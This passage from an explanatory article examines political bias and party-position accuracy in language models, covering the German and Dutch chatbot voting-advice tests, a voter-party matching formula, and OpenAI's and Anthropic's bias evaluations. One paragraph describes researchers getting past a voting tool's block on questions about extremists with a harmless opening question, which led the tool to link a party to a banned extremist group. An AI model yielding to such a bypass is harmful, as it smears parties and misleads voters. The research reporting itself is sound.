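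The way the issues are worded causes a bigger problem. Supporting the policy is left-wing on four of them, such as welfare, and right-wing on the other four, such as law and order. If the data and the model both lean left, both will have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, and that alone produces a high correlation. A model that leaned left by the same amount on all eight issues, whatever its training data contained about each, would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores above, slightly higher than Falcon 2's actual correlation.

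So the correlation is decent evidence that models and their training data lean the same way overall, but poor evidence that a model picks up its stance on each issue from the documents about that issue. Testing that would require putting all eight scores on a scale where positive always means left, then checking whether the issues with the strongest lean in the data also have the strongest lean in the model. There is a hint of this in the results on law and order, where the lean was weak in most of the datasets and most of the models.

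Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation can't establish a cause either. To show one, researchers would have to change the political mix of the training data, retrain the model and measure its stance on each issue.

### Whether some themes are simply vaguer

Low accuracy on a theme might have an innocent explanation: perhaps its questions are so vague that people wouldn't agree on the answers. The human judgements in the training-data study allow a partial check. Two annotators read 200 documents and marked whether each supported, opposed or was neutral towards the eight policies. Their agreement is given as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by chance:

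kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.89 on the environment, 0.80 on migration, 0.70 on the economy and 0.55 on liberal society.

Some themes therefore seem vaguer than others. By a rough calculation, the difference between the environment and liberal society is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the environment and migration could easily be. The definitions suggest why liberal society is vaguer. It covers civil rights, minority protections, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, and a document can easily favour one of these and oppose another. Environmental protection covers climate action, green energy and rules on emissions, which tend to go together.

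But vagueness is a poor explanation for why Llama 2 was more accurate on some themes than others. The model did worst on the environment, which people found the clearest of the eight issues, and 21 points better on liberal society, one of the vaguest.

Judging a long web page also differs from judging a one-line statement. In the 2024 study, three annotators decided which issues each questionnaire statement belonged to, and the themes ranked differently by kappa than they did for documents. Foreign policy scored 0.85 for statements but 0.54 for documents. Liberal society rose to 0.73 for statements, close to the environment's 0.79. A better check on whether a theme is vague would be to have several people independently code the same parties' positions and compute kappa for each theme.

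### Where models stand on American issues

A score from −1 to 1 doesn't show whether a stance is unusual among voters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, updated August 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues put 43 models on the same scale as American voters. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer "support" or "oppose" to 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. On each issue, 0 is the average position of self-described strong Democrats and 1 is the average position of self-described strong Republicans.

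The figures below come from the published scores of 39 models on the 2022 questions. The researchers left out four models that refused too often or gave unstable answers.

| Issue | Median voter | Median model | Models to the left of the average strong Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 36 of 39 |
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | 35 of 39 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 | 32 of 39 |
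| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 | 17 of 39 |
| Police | 0.43 | 0.12 | 16 of 39 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4 of 39 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 2 of 39 |

A single overall score would label the models left-leaning and hide how much their positions vary by issue. Models are clearly to the left of strong Democrats on spending and healthcare. The typical model has almost the same position as strong Democrats on climate and exactly the same position on immigration, but it is close to the median voter on gun control and abortion. The 2024 questions added welfare, where most models were again to the left of strong Democrats, and taxes, where most were between the two parties.

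Scoring to the left of strong Democrats is less extreme than it sounds, because the benchmark is an average over people who sometimes break with their party. Anyone who gives the liberal answer to every question will score to the left of that average. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score, which suggests that they gave identical answers.

The role in the prompt matters too. When the same team asked models to vote on bills as members of Congress, most looked moderate. Removing the instruction to pretend changed the survey answers only modestly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the type of question, based on how models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok voted yes on only three and Mistral on eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so their votes reflect a general tendency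 to vote no and shouldn't count as a stance on any theme.

In the American study, Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The models were mostly near the political centre beforehand, but afterwards all three were close to the average strong Democrat on the 2022 questions. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 gave the conservative answer 46% of the time before this training and 20% after it. The researchers conclude that the later training, rather than pretraining, creates or greatly strengthens the lean. In OLMo 3, by contrast, the lean was already present after pretraining, though weaker.

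I suspect both are partly right. The later training data are the most lopsided, so they could well amplify a lean that began earlier. Models that have only been pretrained are also bad at following instructions, and a model that answers "support" to most proposals by default would score near the centre without having centrist views.

### Testing whether errors follow the model's stance

The model leans left and makes more mistakes about right-wing parties, but these two results alone don't show that the lean causes the mistakes. *Should the democrats move to the left on economic policy?* (2008) finds something similar in people. It analyses how American voters saw George W. Bush and John Kerry, and finds that voters tended to place their own party's candidate near their own views on economic and social issues. A fairly simple test could show whether language models do the same.

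The test needs three facts about each statement: the model's own stance, the party's documented position and the position that the model reports for the party. If the party disagrees with the model's stance and the model gets the party wrong, the error moves the party to the model's side. If the party agrees with the model's stance, an error moves it away. So for each theme:

drift = error rate for positions that differ from the model's stance − error rate for positions that match it

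Suppose that 120 of a theme's 240 party positions match the model's stance and 120 differ from it. If the model gets 36 of the differing positions wrong (30%) and 18 of the matching ones (15%), the drift is 15 points towards the model's own side. A drift near zero would mean that the errors are unrelated to the model's stance.

A positive drift could still have other causes. A left-leaning model disagrees mostly with right-wing parties, and those parties' positions may be harder to report for reasons unrelated to the model's own stance. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that software agents imitating Swiss lawmakers recovered the positions of the Social Democrats and Greens better than those of more conservative parties. It suggests that conservative views may be more varied, and that right-leaning politicians may describe the world more often than they demand a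 specific action.

The most useful cases are therefore parties that depart from their usual side. For a left-leaning model, the possible causes predict different errors:

| Cause of the errors | Right-wing party with a left-wing position | Left-wing party with a right-wing position |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stance | Usually correct | Wrong |
| The party's reputation | Wrong | Wrong |
| A habit of agreeing | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

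Mixtral's mistake about the CDU and women's quotas fits the second row, because the party had taken a position more typical of the left and the model reported the opposite. A tendency to agree may also cause errors. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) found that some errors about right-wing groups in the European Parliament arose because models predicted a vote in favour by default when they were uncertain.

Nobody appears to have published this test theme by theme. The closest study, *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, had models predict how Republicans and Democrats would answer a questionnaire on moral values. The predictions were too high for Republicans and too low for Democrats. If the models had pulled both parties towards their own views, both errors would have gone in the same direction, so this looks more like stereotyping. The models' stance could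 still have had some effect, because people also tend to exaggerate how far the other side is from themselves.

Researchers have measured both Llama 2 13B's knowledge of party positions and its own stance, which allows a rough comparison. The model strongly supported a liberal society, yet was about equally accurate on left-wing and right-wing parties on this theme. On the economy, it leaned slightly towards free markets but made far more mistakes about right-wing parties. Neither result fits the idea that its errors follow its stance. However, the two studies used different statements, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

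A stronger test would compare two models that take opposite sides on the same statements, or one model before and after training that shifts its stance. If the stance causes the errors, the errors about the same party should change with it. The difficulty of the statements couldn't explain that change, because the statements stay the same. Measuring the model's own stance on the 80 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat run, with the same two wordings and three repeats, would add only 480 questions to the 2,880.

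## Checking the effect on voting advice

An error about a party matters most to a voter if it changes which party they choose. This can happen when a chatbot recommends a party based on incorrect positions, or when it misdescribes a party and the voter relies on that description to decide. Most people still don't plan to ask AI for voting advice, but young people are more open to it. In survey results published by the University of Amsterdam (2025) before the Dutch election, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

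### How one misplaced party changes the advice

Atkinson and Saproza use a simple formula to measure how well a party suits a voter:

congruence = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

For each issue, x is the voter's position and z is the party's, both on a scale from 1 to 11. The weight w is how important the issue is to the voter, from 1 to 5. Perfect agreement gives a score of 0, and every disagreement lowers it. The best match is the party with the highest score, meaning the smallest weighted distance from the voter.

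Here is an invented voter with two invented parties. High numbers mean support for lower taxes and fewer social services, for tighter limits on immigration, and for putting economic growth before the climate.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Centre-right party | Far-right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and spending | 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Immigration | 10 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Climate | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

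The weighted distance to the centre-right party is 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 8. The distance to the far-right party is 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 12, so the correct advice is that the centre-right party is closer to the voter.

Suppose a model places the centre-right party at 7 on immigration instead of 9. The party's distance from the voter becomes 3 × 1 + 5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 18, and the model recommends the far-right party, although it reports every other position correctly.

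Position accuracy would not detect this error, because it scores only agreement and disagreement, and the model still places the party on the restrictive side of the scale's midpoint of 6. A theme score of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee good advice on that theme. A model can also get a party's position backwards without changing the advice, if the party was never close to the voter.

An error that moves a party away from the voter changes the advice if the size of the error times the issue's importance is greater than the party's lead. Here the centre-right party leads by 4, and the error reduces that lead by 2 × 5 = 10. If the voter had given immigration an importance of 1, the lead would still be 4, but the error would reduce it by only 2 and the advice would stay the same. A model's errors on a theme are most likely to change the advice for voters who care most about that theme and match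 two parties almost equally well.

### Gemini's advice to 6,022 voters

In a November 2026 paper, Atkinson and Saproza applied the formula to 6,022 people from a large post-election survey who reported voting in Germany's 2025 federal election. The respondents had placed themselves on the three issues above and rated how important each was. The researchers gave these numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 people and asked it to name the party each person should vote for.

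(The paper states that Gemini saw only policy views and priorities, but its description of the files also lists the party each person had voted for. If Gemini could see that column, it didn't simply copy it, because its advice matched the actual vote for only slightly more than a third of people.)

For comparison, the researchers calculated which of seven parties the formula would recommend if it used positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Gemini's recommendation matched this expert-based one for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the expert-based formula, and Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5%.

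Most of the disagreements were between parties on the same side of politics. The additional people matched with the AfD were mainly those the expert-based model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, most of the people who should have been matched with Die Linke were matched with the SPD instead.

Random variation explains only part of the disagreement with the expert-based model. When the researchers ran everything again, 85% of respondents got the same recommendation as before, and the totals for each party hardly changed. At least 17% of all respondents must therefore have received the same party twice when the expert-based model preferred another. The 15% whose recommendation changed got different advice from identical information, which is a separate problem for anyone who asks only once.

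Slightly more than half of the voters would have been closer on the three issues to the party Gemini chose than to the party they voted for, while about 12% would have been further away. The average gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. This comparison favors Gemini, because it had to consider only three issues, while the voters may have chosen their party for other reasons, such as its pension policy or its leader. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and treat the comparison with the expert-based model as the stricter test.

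### What could have caused the extra AfD recommendations

The results don't show whether Gemini misplaces a party on immigration. Atkinson and Saproza raise the possibility: if Gemini rates the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, voters who want less immigration will drift to the AfD, as in the invented example. But Atkinson and Saproza never asked Gemini where it places the parties, and they told it to write only a party's name, so the results contain its recommendations without the positions or reasoning behind them.

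Gemini could also have recommended the AfD more often even if it had every party's position right. They mention that Gemini may use a "directional" rule, under which voters prefer the party that pushes hardest on their side of an issue. The usual version multiplies the issue's importance by the voter's distance from the midpoint and by the party's distance from it, adds the results across issues, and recommends the party with the highest total. With the correct positions from the table, the centre-right party gets 6 + 60 + 8 = 74 and the far-right party gets 6 + 100 + 16 = 122. This leads to the same recommendation as misplacing the party did, so we can't tell from the recommendation alone whether Gemini misplaced the party or used a directional rule.

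They also suggest that Gemini may apply its own weighting of the issues, or that its training data mentions the AfD more often than smaller parties.

Some details fit misplacement of the CDU/CSU better than a directional rule. Most switches were within the left or the right, and the main exception was a sizeable flow from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. This supports misplacement, because a CDU/CSU that looked too moderate on immigration would lose strict voters to the AfD and gain moderate ones from the SPD. A directional rule should have helped Die Linke on the left much as it would help the AfD on the right, but Die Linke lost most of its recommendations. Misplacing the CDU/CSU wouldn't explain those losses either, so there is probably more than one cause.

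A follow-up could first ask Gemini to place the seven parties on the three scales, which takes only 21 answers. The researchers could then rerun the formula with Gemini's placements on immigration and the experts' placements on everything else, and count how many voters get a different recommendation. Repeating this for taxes and climate would show how much the errors on each theme could change the advice. However, the positions a model gives when asked may not be the ones it uses when it recommends a party.

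Changing the prompt in steps would test the recommendations more directly. Each step below keeps the changes made before it.

| Addition to the prompt | What it would mean if the AfD's share fell at this step |
|---|---|
| A list of the seven parties | Gemini had been overlooking some of them |
| The experts' positions for each party | Gemini had been using different positions |
| Letters in place of the party names | The names themselves had influenced the choice |
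| The weighted-distance formula | Gemini had been matching voters by another rule |

The list of parties is worth testing because an ordinary test of party knowledge always names the party, while a model giving voting advice has to come up with the name itself. A model could report all of Die Linke's positions correctly and still hardly ever suggest voting for it.

### The Dutch regulator's test

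The Dutch data protection authority found a similar pattern in October 2025, a week before a national election. It compared four chatbots with the voting advice applications StemWijzer and Kieskompas. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%.

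*Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat) 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. There were 15 parties at the time, all with the same number of profiles, so any two together should have come first in roughly 13% of cases.

According to the Dutch text of the announcement, on the website Security Management, the chatbots almost never put the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP or DENK first. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien add that this was true of BBB and the CDA even when the profile directly matched the party's views. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told them that "one party on the left kind of sucked up all the votes", and that the same happened on the right.

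That is close to what Gemini did in Germany, where it recommended the AfD and the SPD to voters who matched neighbouring parties. A chatbot would produce this result if it identified only which side a voter was on and then named a large party on that side. This would be the voting-advice equivalent of reporting party positions from reputation.

Size and fame can't fully explain the pattern, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage. The German and Dutch percentages aren't comparable, because Atkinson and Saproza used a sample of real voters, most of whom suit a large party, while the Dutch profiles weighted small and large parties equally. The Dutch figures therefore exaggerate how many actual voters would get the wrong party, but they show more clearly which parties the chatbots recommend too rarely.

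The announcement gives no results by theme. Like the German study, it shows what the chatbots recommended, not which positions they attributed to the parties.

### Asking about the parties instead

Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people should ask chatbots about parties rather than ask for a recommendation. Voters who do this choose the matching party themselves, but they still depend on the chatbot's descriptions.

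Two German tools offered this service before the 2025 election, and *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* compared both with the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers. Wahl.Chat, discussed earlier, differed from the parties in 25% of its answers, and WAHLWEISE in 54%. Both tools were supposed to answer from the parties' programmes, which should be easier than answering from memory.

The 54% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted a reply as neutral if WAHLWEISE found no clear position, lacked context or refused to answer. Many of the mismatches may therefore have left voters uninformed rather than misled.

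WAHLWEISE did worse when the question didn't offer "neutral" as an option. The researchers asked about 190 combinations of party and statement, first with that option and then simply whether the party agreed or not. In 99 cases, WAHLWEISE changed its answer from neutral or agreement to disagreement, and it never changed in the other direction. It seems to have treated the lack of a relevant passage as a "no". For example, when asked whether the SPD wanted Germany to continue its military support for Ukraine, WAHLWEISE first found no clear position and then answered that the SPD did not agree. The SPD's programme explicitly supported continuing it.

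The errors caused by a default "no" vary by theme. On immigration, the 2025 questionnaire asked whether Germany should turn away asylum seekers who arrive through another EU country and whether it should keep recruiting skilled workers from abroad. A tool that answered "no" to both would make a party with strict immigration policies look lenient on asylum, and a party with open policies look opposed to recruiting foreign workers.

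Wahl.Chat reversed party positions much less often, but its reversals were not spread evenly across parties. About 8% of its answers on the CDU and the FDP were the opposite of the party's own, or roughly three of the 38 statements for each party. If a voter agreed with the CDU on those three statements and used Wahl.Chat's answers to compare parties, their agreement with the CDU would appear about 8 percentage points too low, which could easily change the order of two parties with similar programmes.

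The researchers also got WAHLWEISE to produce made-up links between parties and extremists. It normally blocked questions about extremist groups, but they got around this by first asking a harmless question about education. WAHLWEISE then named the FDP as the party most likely to share the values of a banned right-wing extremist group, citing a "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude". Few voters would ask this by accident, but someone could do it deliberately to get a damaging screenshot.

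All these figures describe two tools during a few weeks in February 2025. When the researchers repeated some questions shortly before the election, they could no longer reproduce all the results, especially for Wahl.Chat.

### When the evidence is unclear

Peters and colleagues tested three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash). The models made most of their errors when the evidence in the prompt was poor. The table gives their average scores for Germany, which reflect neutral wording and caution as well as faithfulness to the text.

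| Evidence in the prompt | Average score (%) | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97 | Strong political language becomes milder |
| Absent | 86 | Claude and Qwen note the gap, then often answer from memory |
| Vague | 85 | The model infers a position and presents it as the party's |
| Contradictory | 80 | The model picks one position, or merges the two |

Over all the conditions, Claude scored 91.8%, GPT-5.4 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. Dutch scores were somewhat higher, with the models in the same order.

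When the evidence was absent, an answer from memory counted as a failure even if it was right, so these scores don't measure accuracy. Die Linke's score with Qwen was 28 points below the other parties' in that condition, chiefly because Qwen answered from memory more often about Die Linke. The gap doesn't mean that Qwen got Die Linke's positions wrong more often.

Vague evidence is probably the greater risk for voters, because they may not be told that a party's position is unclear. When the text was too vague to settle the position, the models acknowledged this in only 61% of their answers. A model could therefore make up a firm position for a party whose manifesto is evasive about migration.

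To create contradictions, the researchers added a passage with the opposite view from the ideologically closest party that disagreed. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often followed whichever passage came first. If chatbots do the same with search results, the order of the results could determine what voters are told about a party. But the first passage tended to be the party's real position, so the models may have chosen it because they recognised it, and the pattern did not appear in the Dutch test. Swapping the two passages would show which explanation is right. With newer parties such as BSW, the models typically blended the two positions into a compromise that neither passage contained.

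Party names also changed the answers, even when the evidence was clear. Models softened the language of the AfD and Die Linke more than that of other parties. When the researchers hid the names, GPT-5.4 kept more of the original tone. The AfD's results improved the most, while the SPD's hardly changed. A voter who reads a toned-down summary of the AfD's immigration policy may place the party closer to the centre than it is.

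The evidence for this softening is weaker than for the other findings. The Dutch test showed a similar change only when the models answered in English, and it was half as strong. The three models that graded the answers also disagreed more about tone than about other aspects of neutrality. The researchers had also used a language model to rewrite the parties' statements to a standard length, which doubled the frequency of words such as "massive" and "radical". Some of the softening may therefore have brought the text closer to what the parties originally wrote. Peters and colleagues checked for this and found that passages lengthened more in the rewriting weren't softened more often.

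They don't report results by policy issue, so it isn't known whether the models handle vague evidence worse on immigration than on the environment.

### Tests from the 2026 elections

The Dutch authority ran another test before the municipal elections of March 2026, with five chatbots, including Claude. According to the technology company Beeble, less than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often win a large share of the vote. The models probably left these parties out of the comparison altogether, rather than misreporting their positions.

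Purpose-built tools, by contrast, recommended parties that weren't standing. In answers to parliament that month, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the Dutch interior minister shared MPs' concern about AI voting aids that gave advice based on errors and non-existent parties. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline. The minister didn't know how many people had used these tools and said no Dutch authority had the power to act against them.

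Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a study of seven chatbots before the November midterms in the United States. The study found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The broadcaster NPR also tested five chatbots and got four of them to produce lists of candidates to vote for. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

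## Judging a claim that a chat model is politically neutral

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Most developers would want the same of their own models. But a chatbot could be unbiased in one sense and still regularly misreport centre-right parties' positions, so it helps to work out what a developer means by "unbiased" before looking at any scores.

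### Four meanings of "neutral"

| Claim | Measurement that would support it | Does uneven accuracy across themes count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model voices no political opinion | How often it gives a view of its own in ordinary conversations on each theme | No |
| It treats opposing requests alike | Matching requests from the left and the right, with the replies compared | No, unless the replies misstate one side's case more often |
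| It reports every party equally well | Position accuracy for each party within each theme | Only if accuracy also differs between parties within a theme |
| Its errors favour no side | The direction of each error | Only if the errors on a theme mostly point the same way |

A model can avoid voicing opinions by refusing to discuss politics, as Llama 2 often did under its original instructions. Such a refusal doesn't show how much the model knows about parties. The usual stance questionnaires are weak evidence against this kind of neutrality, because researchers tell the model to pick a side. A model that leans left on taxes when forced to choose may never bring up that view with a user.

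Treating opposing requests alike means giving both equally good help. If one user asks for an essay in favour of a carbon tax and another asks for one against it, both should get a serious essay. A model can fail to do this even on a theme where it knows every party's position perfectly.

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gets 80% of positions right for both the SPD and the CDU. It reports the two parties equally well, but if every error replaces a right-wing position with a left-wing one, both parties look further left than they are. Conversely, a model might misreport a small new party three times as often as a large one, with the errors split evenly between making it look too left-wing and too right-wing. Its errors then favour neither left nor right, but the small party could reasonably complain that the model reports its positions less accurately.

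Dalerci and colleagues chose to measure political knowledge rather than political bias. They argue that bias results depend too much on the wording of the prompt, the language and the assumptions needed to attribute a political position to a model, whereas a party's position is on record. That is a good reason to prefer questions with known answers. But a model's knowledge can be lopsided, and the single accuracy figure they report for each model can't show whether it is.

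### Tilts that cancel out

Averages can make a lopsided model look even. Here is an invented model, tested on the same number of left-wing and right-wing parties.

| Theme | Left-wing parties (%) | Right-wing parties (%) | Left-right accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 95 | 65 | +30 |
| Immigration | 65 | 95 | −30 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Accuracy averages 80% for each side and for each theme. If a developer published only those four averages, readers would not see that on the environment, the model is wrong about right-wing parties 35% of the time and about left-wing parties 5% of the time. A voter who mostly cares about the climate gets seven times as many errors about right-wing parties as about left-wing ones, and the opposite tilt on immigration doesn't help that voter.

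One remedy is to ignore the plus and minus signs when averaging the gaps, which gives 30 points here instead of 0. But chance alone also produces gaps, and without the signs they no longer cancel. If a perfectly even model is 80% accurate and the test has 40 statements per theme and three parties on each side, the average gap without signs will be about 4 points. With only two statements per theme and seven parties on each side, it will be about 12. Both figures assume independent answers, which is generous. An even model should therefore get a small average gap, and a gap of zero would be suspicious.

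A second invented model has the opposite profile.

| Theme | Left-wing parties (%) | Right-wing parties (%) | Left-right accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Immigration | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The model's accuracy differs by 30 points between themes, about the same as in the published Llama 2 table, but on each theme it is equally accurate for both sides. It needs better information about environmental policy, and a user should be wary of its answers on the subject, but the theme scores are not evidence of political bias. The only remaining worry is that the errors may lean one way. If the 40% of environmental answers that are wrong all make parties look greener than they are, the model still misleads people in that direction.

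Nearly all of Llama 2's gaps favoured the left, so they did not cancel out. A newer model with a smaller overall gap could have improved on every theme, or it could have developed a tilt to the right on one theme that offsets its tilt to the left on others. Only a table that covers both sides and every theme can show which happened.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

OpenAI wrote five questions on each of about 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. On the border, for example, the charged liberal version asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion. A language model then grades each reply for five kinds of bias:

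- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a valid reason

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a request about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grader compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and records whether each reply mentions opposing arguments and whether the model refused.

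| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 | 1,350 pairs |
| Topics | About 100 | 150 |
| Models | Four of its own | Two of its own and four competitors |
| Grader | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Breakdown of results | By slant of the question and kind of bias | By model |
| Results by theme | No | No |
| Accuracy about parties | No | No |

OpenAI's scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Its older models scored 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3) at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, a drop of about 0.03 or 0.04. When bias appeared, it was mostly the model voicing opinions, covering one side more fully or echoing the user's charged language. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This might reflect a left-wing lean, but the two sets of questions are worded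 differently, and the liberal ones may be more provocative.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because "all responses" includes help with recipes and spreadsheets, the rate among political responses could be much higher. For example, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones if one response in 100 were about politics, and 10% if one in 1,000 were.

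In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of the pairs even-handedly, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is hard to interpret too, since Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions on being even-handed, and GPT-5 ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the result. (Gemini also ran without one and came first, so the lack of a system prompt doesn't guarantee a low score.)

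The cancelling problem applies to this score as well. At 94%, roughly 81 of the 1,350 pairs were uneven, but the score doesn't show which side got the better reply in those pairs or which topics they covered. If immigration made up 15 topics, with nine pairs each, it would have 135 pairs. If all 81 uneven pairs were among them, the model would be even-handed on only 40% of the immigration pairs and still score 94% overall. That worst case is surely not what happened, but the published average doesn't rule out milder versions of it. Anthropic has released the prompts and the grading instructions, so anyone could sort the topics into themes and check each one.

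Breaking down OpenAI's test by subject would leave fewer questions in each group. *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*, a summary on the site AI News, gives some groups' shares of the topics: 20.8% on government and institutions, 16.8% on culture and identity, 13.9% on public services and 12.9% on the economy and work. The environment is one of the smaller groups, so it has at most about 12 topics, or 60 questions. That would be enough to detect a large tilt but not a modest one.

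### Models grading models

Both companies grade replies with one of their own models, which is also one of the models being tested. To check whether this skewed the grades, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the replies again, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

High agreement shows that the graders apply the instructions consistently, but not that they are right, because two models trained on similar text could share the same bias. If both wrongly judged left-wing arguments to be slightly better supported, they would still agree with each other. Human agreement may be lower because people from different sides disagree about what a fair answer looks like. If so, grading by model loses the information in that disagreement.

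Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Two graders with the same instructions can therefore disagree about whether such a reply is fair treatment.

### Why these tests miss errors about parties

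Neither company checks what its model says about parties against an answer key. A model could write two equally long, fluent and well-argued replies on the healthcare policies of Democrats and Republicans, yet attribute to one party a policy that party has never held. The grader checks for equal depth and engagement, so it would probably pass the pair.

The same thing could happen with OpenAI's questions. One of them, which OpenAI classes as neutral with a liberal slant, asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border. To answer, a model has to describe what conservatives think. OpenAI's grader would mark the reply down for sneering or being one-sided. It might detect a blatant mistake about conservative views, but none of the five kinds of bias covers getting the other side's position wrong.

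Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours includes describing each side's views in terms that the side itself "would recognize and support", an idea known as the Ideological Turing Test. This would be a decent test of party knowledge if real party members judged the descriptions. The three criteria in the published evaluation don't include it.

Users' impressions have the same limitation. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave answers that users considered more neutral and trusted more. Such impressions help in judging tone, but a user who doesn't know the CDU's position on women's quotas can't notice when an answer gets it wrong, and might trust a calmly worded error more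 than a sharply worded correct answer.

Both companies have since replaced the models in these tests. Anthropic has published political bias assessments with its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, so the documents for a current Claude model are a better source for its figures than the 2025 scores.

### What US federal buyers require

The US federal government also requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles.

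"Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

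Where a party stands is a factual question, so position accuracy fits better under truth-seeking than under neutrality. The neutrality principle mostly covers what developers do on purpose, and a model that misreports right-wing parties more often because of gaps in its training data has not been intentionally slanted. Even a deliberate slant may be acceptable if the developer is open about it, since vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

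The duty to acknowledge uncertainty could be the hardest to meet when a model answers questions about parties. The 2026 models that Peters and colleagues tested often assigned a firm position to a party whose text was vague.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these has to include a test of political bias.

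An agency that wants more assurance can ask the vendor for the methods and results of its bias evaluations. The memo's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which is essentially Anthropic's method. The agency can also ask what instructions the model has for handling incomplete or contradictory information, and how its scores on ambiguous questions compare with those on straightforward ones. The memo suggests that models for public use may need this extra scrutiny. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

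Neither the order nor the memo mentions the positions of political parties or test results broken down by theme. A vendor could meet both with one average score or, in simpler cases, with no political score.

Agencies have applied these instructions in different ways:

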